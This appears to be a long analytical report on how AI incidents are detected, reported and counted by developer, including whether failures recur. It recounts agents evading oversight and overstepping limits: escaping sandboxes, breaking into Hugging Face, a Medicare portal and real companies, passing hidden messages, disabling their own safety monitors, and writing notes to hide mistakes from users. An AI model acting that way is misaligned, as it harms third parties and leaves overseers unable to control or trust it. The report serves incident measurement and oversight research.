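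Dividing incidents by the number of tasks can mislead for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, because their tasks are getting longer. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. An agent that works for eight hours has far more chances to go wrong than one that works for five minutes, so incidents per task could rise even as incidents per hour of work fell.

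An agent's permissions also affect the chance of harm. If a large developer gives its agents access to email, payments and company servers while a small one offers only a chat window, their incident rates per task would differ even if they used the same model. A fair comparison would count separately the tasks in which an agent could send money, change files or reach the internet. User counts could not replace these task counts, because the model in the Hugging Face incident had no users outside OpenAI.

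## Are large developers' failures more often found and reported?

An AI incident reaches a public database only if somebody notices it and somebody makes it public. The share of incidents recorded, from the earlier equation, is therefore the product of two chances:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of publication

The chance of publication here means the chance that an incident becomes public once somebody has noticed it.

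Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. If half of the first developer's incidents and a twentieth of the second's reach the database, it will list 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Smaller differences in how often incidents are noticed and how often noticed incidents are published can combine to produce this tenfold gap. For example, if people notice 62.5% of the first developer's incidents and publish 80% of those, half reach the database. If they notice 25% of the second developer's incidents and publish 20% of those, a twentieth do.

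Counting repeat incidents widens the gap further. If two developers each average two true incidents a year, the Poisson formula gives each a 59% chance of a true repeat, meaning at least two incidents in a year. With the same recording shares, the database would record an average of one incident a year from the first developer and 0.1 from the second. The chance of a recorded repeat is then 26% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The better-watched developer is more than fifty times as likely to have a recorded repeat, although both have the same true incident rate.

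The five leading listed companies have 120 to 175 times as many recorded incidents per company as the other listed companies. For differences in recording alone to produce that gap, the databases would have to have recorded fewer than 1% of the other companies' incidents, even if they caught every one of the five's. That is plausible for silly chatbot answers but much less plausible for wrongful arrests and deaths, especially at publicly traded companies.

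### Publication

AIID depends on news coverage, but its editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors don't submit all of that coverage to the database. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes him calling the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Closer scrutiny of one developer can presumably also raise its total above another's.

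The news story also has to name the developer, and according to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When reporters cover a scam on Facebook without naming the tool behind it, the incident is counted against Meta but not against the toolmaker, which may be tiny.

Companies rarely report AI incidents in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with these filings and found that companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Of those, 27 were in "current" filings, which companies make between their regular reports, and six were in annual or quarterly ones. The 1.7% doesn't include blog posts or press statements. The study also can't show how many incidents companies kept entirely to themselves, since all 1,901 were already in a public database.

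Allmendinger and colleagues don't measure how much the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A researcher could measure this for self-driving cars, because US operators have to report crashes to NHTSA whether or not the press covers them. The researcher would divide each operator's AIID entries by its reported crashes of similar severity. If Waymo had an entry for one serious crash in five and a smaller operator for one in twenty, Waymo's crashes would be four times as likely to appear in AIID. Abraham and colleagues made a similar comparison between AIID and California's collision reports, but they used monthly totals for the whole industry, so their results can't distinguish between operators.

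### Detection

Large AI developers monitor their systems in several layers. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Slower, more thorough programs then examine the conversations the filters flag, and others periodically search the stored logs for failures the filters missed. People have to check the alerts, and there can be a great many, so a small developer may be able to afford the filters but not the staff to check what they flag.

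Even good monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A product with more users has more people who might complain, so popularity helps a developer learn of its failures even without better monitoring.

In September 2026, it became clearer how much monitoring can find. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models did things that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Models had hijacked websites, escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments) and tried to evade the programs monitoring them. Some of these attempts failed. These episodes outnumber the 9,001 incidents in the three public databases combined, and they come mainly from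 two companies.

Most of the episodes wouldn't count as AI incidents, though. According to Mills's sources, most were not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests in which researchers tried to make the model misbehave. For example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete without escaping.

The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from. Mills reports that companies such as Anthropic carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 20,000 episodes came from 400,000 runs, one run in twenty went wrong. OpenAI, however, said its own review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and 20,000 episodes in two billion runs would be one in 100,000.

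Other published figures don't settle the matter, because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Examples of misbehaviour that OpenAI published on 16 September |
| Over 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, according to California |
| Over 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified about its agents' activity by 26 September |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes under examination at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside research groups |

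The six examples accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on when the company will disclose such behaviour. The second figure is from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 and attributes the number to the company. The third is from Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The second and third figures don't contradict each other, because one loss of control could affect several organisations and OpenAI may have notified some about minor activity. But a database based on the first row would list six OpenAI incidents, while another might list a hundred for the same period.

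OpenAI found much of this by searching old records. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). Few small developers could pay for a search like that, and they would have far fewer runs to search. Testing is hard to place in the formula because each additional run gives a model another chance to misbehave and the developer another chance to catch it. A developer that did no testing would have no incidents on record until its product reached the public.

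Large developers can also fail to detect their own incidents. According to the California complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Two months after disclosing the attack, OpenAI was still trying to work out everything its agents had done, Reuters reported (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

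OpenAI will soon face closer outside scrutiny than almost any other developer. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, and reports will follow. Those reports could raise the number of incidents recorded for OpenAI in 2027 even if its models misbehave less.

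### Two cases from 2026

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give an unusually exact timeline for one incident. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

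Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in on 19 September, three months after it happened.

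The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The California complaint uses more alarming language, referring to attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information.

Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the agent before OpenAI wrote. Without OpenAI's search of its old runs, the incident might never have been recorded. A smaller developer that kept no logs would have no recorded incident, even if its agent had done the same thing.

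In the second case, by contrast, the developer knew and the public did not. In May 2026, the security firm Irregular tested whether one of Google's Gemini models could break into a simulated company. The simulated company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's service. In two other tests, it entered the systems of two more companies using login details it had found in public online repositories. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

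Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* says that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but chose not to tell the public. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them, and only because the Wall Street Journal had asked. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google argued that the breaches did no harm and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay people to find security flaws.

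Google's size may have helped the story to come out. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse. Reporters therefore had an obvious reason to ask, and the Wall Street Journal probably would not have put the same question to a start-up with ten employees.

Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Anews. It told reporters that the Gemini case matched the earlier ones. Databases that list incidents by developer would attribute the Gemini case and the others to four different companies, although the same contractor was involved each time. Developers that never hire a firm to test whether their models can hack have no such incidents to disclose.

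Both cases are also missing from the largest count of AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues collected their records in the first eight days of September, when the Gemini breaches and the Medicare break-in had happened but were not yet public. Any count of recent incidents will miss some that only a developer knows about or that no one has discovered yet.

### Can large developers conceal more?

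Google's silence supports the objection that large companies may hide more of their failures than small ones do, if they have more lawyers and more to lose from bad publicity. Contrary to the scrutiny explanation, their true share of incidents would then be higher than their share in the databases.

McGregor, who founded AIID, thinks the law discourages companies from writing down their failures. A detailed account helps engineers fix a product, but people who sue the company can demand to see it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 more lawsuits waiting on the outcome. He says companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The incentive is probably strongest at large companies,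 because they have more users who might sue and more money to pay damages.

California's complaint makes the more specific accusation that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI has said that it made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. Its spokesperson also objected, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has an interest in the scrutiny explanation, which this objection relies on.

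Large companies can also have a lawful reason for disclosing less. US securities law requires them to report risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident that could ruin a small company may be trivial relative to Alphabet's revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for Amazon's filings, which had warned of the relevant kind of risk before only 8 of the company's 150 incidents. Apple's filings had done so before 12 of 72.

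A large developer may detect more of its incidents but also conceal more of them, and the two effects can cancel out. If it notices 90% of its incidents and lets 10% of those become public, 9% of its incidents are on public record. The share is the same for a small developer that notices 10% of its incidents and can conceal only 10% of those.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on who else sees the failure. A developer can't easily hide a robotaxi crash or a chatbot conversation that a family finds on a dead teenager's phone. Fame is likely to raise the recorded count of such cases, since the user or the family already has the evidence and reporters want the story. A failure during internal testing may have no outside witness, so its publication depends mostly on the developer. But outsiders sometimes discover these failures too. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue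 AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Such researchers are more likely to look for traces of OpenAI's agents than for those of a company they have never heard of.

The owner of the affected system may also prefer to keep an incident private. After the Medicare break-in, a Services Australia executive wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". Government staff were worried that the company would announce the incident before they were ready. OpenAI's new disclosure policy limited their time to prepare. News reports said the company would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve.

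OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they are significant. This policy will make its record harder to compare with those of other developers, because a developer with the same failures and no such policy would look safer.

### Reporting laws

Mandatory reporting could reduce these differences, as it did for data breaches and robotaxi crashes, but the new AI laws have their own size thresholds.

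California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Whatever their revenue, they must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues explain that they normally have 15 days to do so, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Only these larger developers can be fined under the act, by up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident.

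A training run of 10^26 operations costs far more than most start-ups can raise, so SB 53's compute threshold works as a size threshold even though it doesn't mention revenue or staff. But it is based on training compute, not number of users, so a company that offers a companion chatbot built on a smaller model has no duty to report under the law, even if many teenagers use it.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on the provider's size. A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. That duty will again fall mostly on developers with a lot of computing power.

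Only very serious events qualify under any of these rules. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, even if nobody gets hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of that law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Neither the Medicare break-in nor the Gemini breaches injured anyone, so neither would likely have met California's test.

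McGregor is more hopeful about reporting of security incidents, which governments already have experience collecting. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. But if reporting is voluntary, the companies most willing to report will again appear to have the most incidents.

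The thresholds will have less effect on AIID than on governments' own records, because the reports go to officials. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's system requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities but not to the public. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised yearly totals. If the total for a year is ten critical incidents, researchers won't be able to tell whether ten developers had one each or one developer had all ten.

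## Does one incident make another more likely at the same developer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether one AI incident changes a developer's chance of having another. The best clues come from 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped closed environments again within days of one repair, and once more in September after a far larger repair, so at least one failure recurred. But many of the incidents disclosed later that year had happened before the famous ones, and the same testing contractor was behind several incidents at different companies.

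### Why counts can't answer the question

Greenwood and Yule met this problem in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions* (1920), which studied accidents among munitions workers. A few workers had far more accidents than chance would produce. They may have been more accident-prone throughout (a stable difference), or a first accident may have changed their chance of a second, for instance by making them nervous (event dependence). A model with stable differences fitted the counts well, but mathematicians later showed that event dependence can produce exactly the same counts.

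Criminologists who study repeat victims call the two explanations "flag" and "boost". A house with a weak back door is flagged because any burglar can see the weakness, so different burglars may break in at different times. A boost happens when the first burglary makes another more likely, because the burglar now knows the layout and what is still worth taking.

An invented example shows that a list of counts can completely hide the difference. Suppose 1,000 developers have 1,000 incidents in a year. In the stable-difference version, each developer has a fixed rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution, so most are low and a few are high. In the event-dependence version, every developer starts with a rate of 0.69 incidents a year, and each incident adds 0.69 to that developer's rate.

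| Incidents in the year | Developers, if all have the same fixed rate | Developers, with stable differences | Developers, with event dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 500 | 500 |
| One | 368 | 250 | 250 |
| Two | 184 | 125 | 125 |
| Three or more | 80 | 125 | 125 |

Both versions have more developers with three or more incidents than chance alone would produce, and their counts are identical.

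A second year of data helps distinguish stable differences from event dependence, but only if use stays constant. With stable differences, the industry has about 1,000 incidents again. With event dependence, it has about 2,000, because the first year's incidents raised every developer's rate. But if use doubled every year, stable differences would also produce 2,000. Both explanations would then predict the same pattern of incident dates, so even a complete record of those dates could not distinguish them without data on use.

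The example also shows why improvement after a bad year is weak evidence that a developer has learned from its incidents. If the differences between developers are stable and use is constant, developers that had three incidents in the first year average two in the second. This happens even though none of them has learned anything, because some of the first year's incidents were bad luck.

### A model with exposure and past incidents

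A hazard model can include all the competing influences at once. At any moment, a developer's rate of new incidents might be

rate = E × exp(a + u + cN)

E is the developer's exposure at that moment, such as the number of tasks its agents run each week. The term a is the industry's average risk, and u is how much this developer consistently differs from that average. N is the number of incidents the developer has already had. Because exp is the exponential function, adding to the sum in brackets multiplies the rate.

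One incident makes another more likely if c is positive. If c is 0.1, for example, each past incident raises the rate by about 11%, and five raise it by 65%. That could happen because staff get used to failures, as Barkett and colleagues argue, or because one incident leaves behind something that makes the next one easier. If c is −0.1, each incident lowers the rate by about 10%, which would suggest that the developer learns from its failures. If c is zero, past incidents may still help predict future ones, but only because they are evidence of a high u.

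Leaving out u would make one incident seem to raise the chance of another when it doesn't. In the invented example with stable differences, developers with three incidents in the first year have four times as many in the second as developers with none. Without u in the model, c would have to account for that gap, and the estimate would be that each incident raises the rate by about 59%.

Large developers might be more incident-prone from the start (a higher u). The effect of one incident on the risk of another (c) might also depend on size, if large developers learn more or less from each incident than small ones do. Estimating this second effect would require data on many developers of different sizes with several incidents each, and few small developers have that many on record.

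An AI developer's u is also less stable than a factory worker's, because the developer can replace its main AI model within months, and the new one may behave quite differently. A better version of the statistical model would have a lasting term for the organisation and a separate term for each AI model. It would also let an incident's effect fade over time, since a break-in last week probably matters more than one three years ago.

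### What organisations do after a failure

Research on other industries suggests that organisations learn from failure, though not equally. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that US airlines whose past accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. The benefit was mainly for specialist airlines, while generalists learned more from other airlines' experience. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes. How much they learned depended on their previous experience and on how serious the failure was.

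Generalist airlines aren't necessarily large, so neither result directly shows how size affects learning. But Alphabet and Meta, which run search, advertising, social media and chatbots, look more like generalists than Character.AI does. If the airline result also holds for AI developers, Alphabet and Meta might learn less from their own varied failures than a developer with one product would.

Buckman and colleagues expected organisations to improve their security after a data breach. Their example is the American retailer Target, which became an early US adopter of chip-and-PIN card payments after thieves stole customers' card details. Their hazard model can't fully test whether organisations learn from a breach, because each organisation enters the data with its first one, leaving no earlier period for comparison. The model also doesn't account for lasting differences between organisations.

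The paper does contain a relevant result that it doesn't discuss. The main version of its model keeps the hazard of another breach constant over time. Two other versions let the hazard rise or fall, and in both it rose. In one of them, an organisation two years after a breach had about 1.6 times the hazard of an organisation one year after. If a breach made another more likely in the short term, the hazard should have been highest soon after the breach. The rising hazard could mean that organisations take more care for a while after a breach and then relax. It could also mean that the list of breaches became more complete over those years.

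*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what follows an AI incident. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to record what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository.

| Recorded response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
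| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% |

The AI companies made 109 of the 112 design changes. LinkedIn, for example, changed a name-prediction algorithm to reduce its gender bias. Microsoft discontinued its chatbot Tay after fixes failed to stop its offensive messages.

A developer with no recorded change may still have made one. Xiao and colleagues warn that companies may make internal changes without announcing them, and journalists rarely return to a minor incident to find out. The language model used for coding agreed with human coders on 87% of judgments about actions, so its error rate across all types of action was larger than the share of incidents with a design change. The paper also doesn't track developers after an incident, so it can't show whether those that changed a design had fewer incidents later.

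Developers sometimes describe such changes themselves. After incidents in which a model that works for long periods got around a safeguard, OpenAI began to monitor the direction of a whole session instead of judging each action separately, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen. Whether this learning lasts depends on where a company applies it. For example, when the Hugging Face incident happened, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began.

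### OpenAI's repairs and pauses

OpenAI's account of July 2026 contains the clearest recurrence on public record. In May, agents in its training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal software server. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed both behaviours by the end of the month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios reported.

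The agents' activity then knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board, although the people running the repair didn't know the board's significance. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was finished, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

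The July escape was a recurrence by the definition used here, since part of OpenAI had known about the failure since May. The failure happened again at least partly because that knowledge hadn't reached the people making the repair. This fits what Barkett and colleagues call "structural secrecy".

Two details from the same investigation suggest event dependence. Axios reports that in a separate run on 19 July, another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator rights. The earlier incident directly made this one possible. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means. Agents tried this more and more often during one training run. A model can therefore become more likely to repeat a failure even if its developer's staff are getting more careful.

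OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was much larger than the July repair. It quarantined the research model that had driven the attack and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026) and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also required monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

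On 20 September, an agent in training escaped again. While trying to identify the author of a blog post, it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. These times come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Staff may not have broken the 30-minute rule, because OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some escapes of this kind.

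It seems fairest to call this a recurrence of the July failure by a new route, though under a narrow definition it would be a different failure. An agent had again reached the internet from a closed environment, two months after OpenAI learned how serious that could be, but the gap in the network was different and the consequences were far milder. OpenAI's later review found other cases in which agents had used this new route, so the 20 September incident probably wasn't the first.

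OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for a second time. It added two independent blocks, either of which should stop the same kind of escape, and decided not to return the model involved to training. Teams of its own AI agents then tried to break out of the strengthened environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed on 1 October.

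This time the agents trained without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes by late October.

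Within a week of the restart, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). This looks like a new failure, since neither agent escaped to the internet and blocking internet access wouldn't have prevented it.

### Older events that came out later

Several of the OpenAI incidents that became public in the autumn happened before the Hugging Face break-in. The Medicare break-in happened in June and became public in September. It also emerged in September that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki to communicate. According to SiliconANGLE, they first managed to write on the wiki on 24 May and stopped on 22 June. OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour mostly as a research question, which helps explain why the public heard about it so late.

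The six examples of misbehaviour that OpenAI published on 16 September also mix old and recent events. It discovered at least five of them between 25 May and 9 August, judging by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The earliest dated from the previous October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A chart based on publication dates would show a burst of failures after the August pause, although most or all of these six came before it.

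An independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May, so the July break-in was not their first attempt. Reuters reported the finding on the day OpenAI published its six examples, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*.

Anthropic's record has the same problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a system that monitors for misuse by business customers without storing their data. Because that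 system monitors customers, it would not have prevented the breaches in the tests.

In September Anthropic revealed a fourth case, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. This appears to be the case that the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page attributes to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved during training. Anthropic released the finished model in February 2026, so the early version's break-in probably took place before the other three. If so, the fourth case doesn't show that the changes failed.

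Another batch of incidents became public on 9 October. Claude models had submitted forms they shouldn't have and got around restrictions on public data, sometimes on US government websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and said they had little real-world effect. Anthropic then restricted some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training. No disclosure so far shows that the same failure happened again at Anthropic after that change.

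### One contractor, several developers

Anthropic's three breaches in July's disclosure all came from tests run with Irregular, a contractor that OpenAI, Google and Meta also used. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case. Irregular had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. The made-up target had the same name as a real website, which the model broke into. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a company whose web address matched that of a fictional target, and so did Gemini.

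Irregular told OpenAI that the same testing environment had produced related incidents at other labs. A single setup error may therefore have caused incidents at several developers. In Meta's case, Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in another company's service. Later, one of Meta's agents gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address. This was not a recurrence of the first incident, because it involved a consumer product and a different mistake.

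These cases break the hazard model's assumption that incidents at different developers are independent. Adding a term for the testing firm, shared by all its clients, would largely fix this. But part of the risk still comes from the developer, whose models behaved differently when the testers made similar mistakes. Across four runs, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, whereas another Anthropic model stopped once it had recognised this.

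Irregular paused the tests and has since added safeguards to the testing environment. If its setup was the main cause, these safeguards should lower the incident rate at all its clients, including any that learned nothing themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), another tester, had a related problem in the same week that Irregular alerted OpenAI. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July. It recorded 19 events in which they went beyond the test's limits, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by another lab's models. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The AI Incident Database names the other lab as Anthropic and records all 19 events as one incident.

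In one of the events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public view, so one developer's incident helped cause another's. The model above does not include this kind of event dependence, because N is the number of a developer's own past incidents.

Some failures recur across the industry even when no shared contractor is involved. The AI Incident Database lists two cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's files or database, one in which Claude Opus 5 reset a live database, and another in which Anthropic's coding tool deleted about 48,000 project files. Because rival companies' coding agents failed in similar ways, the cause is more likely to be something the agents share, such as permission to delete files without asking, than the way one company works.

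### Recurring, new or reported late

| Developer | Later event | When it happened | Relation to earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents regain internet access after the server repair | By 8 July | Recurrence |
| OpenAI | Two actions beyond the limits of AISI's test | 25–28 July | Similar behaviour, but with internet access allowed |
| OpenAI | Medicare break-in | June | Older event, reported late |
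| OpenAI | Agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | Recurrence by a new route |
| OpenAI | Agents disable or weaken monitoring | 3 and 6 October | New |
| Anthropic | Fourth break-in during a test | Probably before February | Older event, reported late |
| Anthropic | Misuse of government and other websites | Before late September | Older events, reported late |
| Meta | Agent gives out a seller's address | Not known | New |

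The AI Incident Database lists many more OpenAI cases. By 28 November, its page on agent developers had at least 16 incidents whose titles name the company. Seven of them are numbered between 1797 and 1807, so editors probably added them at about the same time. These seven include malicious packages on a software registry and ChatGPT users' images on outside websites. The titles don't show when the events took place, so the cluster could be several failures within about a month or older ones that OpenAI found when it searched its records.

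Dates in the database can create false clusters in another way. The database dates all three of Anthropic's July entries to 30 July, when the company disclosed them, but dates the Hugging Face break-in to 11 July, when it happened. A researcher who took these dates at face value would find three Anthropic incidents on the same day, which would look like very strong event dependence.

Better detection can have the same effect. OpenAI's security alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first agent reached the internet, whereas in September the monitoring took about 15 minutes. If an incident leads a developer to halve its true rate of failures but triple the share it finds and publishes, its recorded rate rises by half, and the estimate of c would be positive even though the developer had become safer. This bias is probably strongest at large developers, which have the resources to search years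 of records after an embarrassing incident.

Pauses in training distort the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two of the roughly nine weeks between the Hugging Face investigation and the September escape. Fewer runs mean fewer chances to fail, so incidents would have become less frequent even if a repair had done nothing. To tell whether a repair worked, a researcher would need the number of escapes per run before and after it.

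OpenAI has published something close to this for only one of the failures. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote notes for its own later use telling it to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI found this behaviour in 2.15% of that model's notes and 0.27% of those by the later GPT-6 Astra, according to TRT Haber. The failure recurred at about an eighth of the rate. These figures are shares of each model's notes, so a difference in the amount of training can't explain the fall. Other differences between the models could still explain it, rather than anything OpenAI learned.

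## Do breach findings apply to failures that begin in the model's behaviour?

The breach research applies only partly to AI behaviour failures. Its strongest evidence on size comes from hacks, which require an outsider who wants to get in. A chatbot can encourage a delusion, or a coding agent can delete a database, without any outsider involved. Breach records also include accidents, which are more like these failures.

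| | Intrusion | Accidental disclosure | Behaviour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attacker who chooses a target | An employee's mistake | Ordinary use or testing of the model |
| What grows with size | Valuable data, and systems to defend | Employees, devices and files | Users, tasks and different models |
| What a repair changes | The way in | A procedure or a setting | The model, its instructions or its permissions |
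| Who gets the count | The organisation that held the data | The organisation that held the data | The developer, the deployer or both |

### Failures without an attacker

Hackers' preference for large targets can't explain failures that have no attacker. The complexity explanation applies better, because a model connected to more systems has more combinations that can go wrong, even without an attacker. Fame also matters, but it attracts more reporters rather than more hackers, so it raises the number of behaviour failures recorded without raising the number that occur.

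Accidental disclosures should increase with the number of emails and files an organisation handles, much as a chatbot's failures increase with the number of conversations it has. But the breach studies don't separately estimate how size affects accidents, so they can't provide the most useful comparison for chatbot failures.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers AI agents and separates attacks from other failures. The researchers gathered 602 candidate reports and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They recorded how each event came to light and whether it harmed a real person or organisation.

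| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

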